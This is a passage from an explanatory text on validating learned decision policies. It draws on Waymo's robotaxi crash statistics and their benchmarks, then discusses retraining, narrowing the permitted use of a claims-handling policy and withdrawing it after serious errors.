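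|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| At intersections or from the side | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front to rear | 0.52 (0.42–0.64) | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| With a pedestrian | 0.07 (0.03–0.15) | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| With a motorcyclist | 0.18 (0.08–0.36) | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The two columns measure different things and sort crashes slightly differently, but both show a large overall reduction. The independent figures are too uncertain to show whether there was a reduction for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, since the figure for cyclists is based on three crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that is based on two crashes over a distance that Collision Repair Mag gives as about 555,000 miles. In many of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit a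 Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

### Objections to the comparison

The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but a reader who disagrees with it will get a much smaller reduction for San Francisco.

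Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or have an old car, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers may mostly show the value of automatic braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. That answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk or distracted drivers. Comparing robotaxis with average drivers is the right way to estimate what happens when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary car, but not to determine whether it drives as well as an alert person would.

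The comparison also leaves out freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nearly half of the Waymo cars were empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. But Waymo's airbag figures, which don't depend on passengers, show the same 82% reduction.

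Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. Waymo's total is close to that, but the calculation assumes one unchanged system, and Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software and hardware.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted by Infobae, says that summary figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A car that blocks an ambulance does not appear in the crash record unless there is a collision.

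The biggest gap in Waymo's safety page, for validating a learned policy, is the lack of information on how much of the driving a learned policy does and how much separate checks do. The safety record covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and the remote staff who answer questions from cars in confusing situations. If a separate check prevents most of the policy's mistakes, the same policy would do much worse without it. To separate the policy's performance from the check's, we would need to know how often the check overrides the policy. The warehouse should log this for its arm. An arm that needs 40 emergency stops a day has a worse policy than one that needs two in the same conditions, even if neither has ever touched a hand.

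Pooling versions can also hide a recent decline in safety. An outsider can partly get around this by subtracting one quarterly edition's totals from the next edition's. The Waymo figures imply about 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles through March 2026, and about 183 in 271.3 million through June. The latest 50.7 million miles therefore had about 27 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the roughly 161 implied by the benchmark and in line with the earlier record. This check is nearly useless for serious injuries, because the whole record contains only about three such crashes.

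Outsiders can't do even this for most other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS warns that the current data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

### Acting on the findings

If the reviewers find a mistake that the policy will probably repeat, the shop can retrain the policy on corrected cases. It should also include randomly audited claims of the same kind. If the new training data contains 40 false claims from long-standing customers and no valid ones, the policy may learn to distrust all such customers. The shop should keep some corrected cases out of the training data to test whether the retrained policy gets similar cases right.

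Retraining produces a new policy, so the shop has to repeat the earlier tests. A correction for old customers may change decisions about new ones. The probabilities may also shift, so that a threshold of 0.9 no longer has the same effect. An alarm that reads the policy's activations may stop working because the activations have changed.

Narrowing the permitted use is quicker. If the policy is right on 96% of 10,000 claims but only 60% of the 200 for refurbished phones, the shop can send those 200 to clerks. The policy's accuracy on the rest is then 96.7%, which the shop can calculate from existing results because the policy itself hasn't changed. The program around it has changed, though, so the shop still has to test whether the new rule catches every refurbished phone, whether claimants start to describe refurbished phones as new, and whether the clerks can handle the extra work.

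The shop or the warehouse should withdraw the policy if it can't find the cause of a serious error, or can't keep the policy away from the situations that trigger it. It should also withdraw the policy after an error that earlier tests had supposedly ruled out, because the tests are then in doubt as well.

A single crash is weak evidence of how often a system fails, but it can reveal a fault that will recur. Teoh and colleagues recall that single crashes ended two driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Reviewers of the Cruise crash should judge the car's reaction when the person landed in front of it separately from its decision to keep moving afterwards. The collision may have been unavoidable, but a car that drives on with a person underneath will do so again until engineers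 change it.

A policy that returns to use after being withdrawn needs the full set of tests, even if its weights are the same. The clerks or older version that replaced it will have changed which claims people send, so the policy's last test results describe the claims people sent before it was withdrawn.
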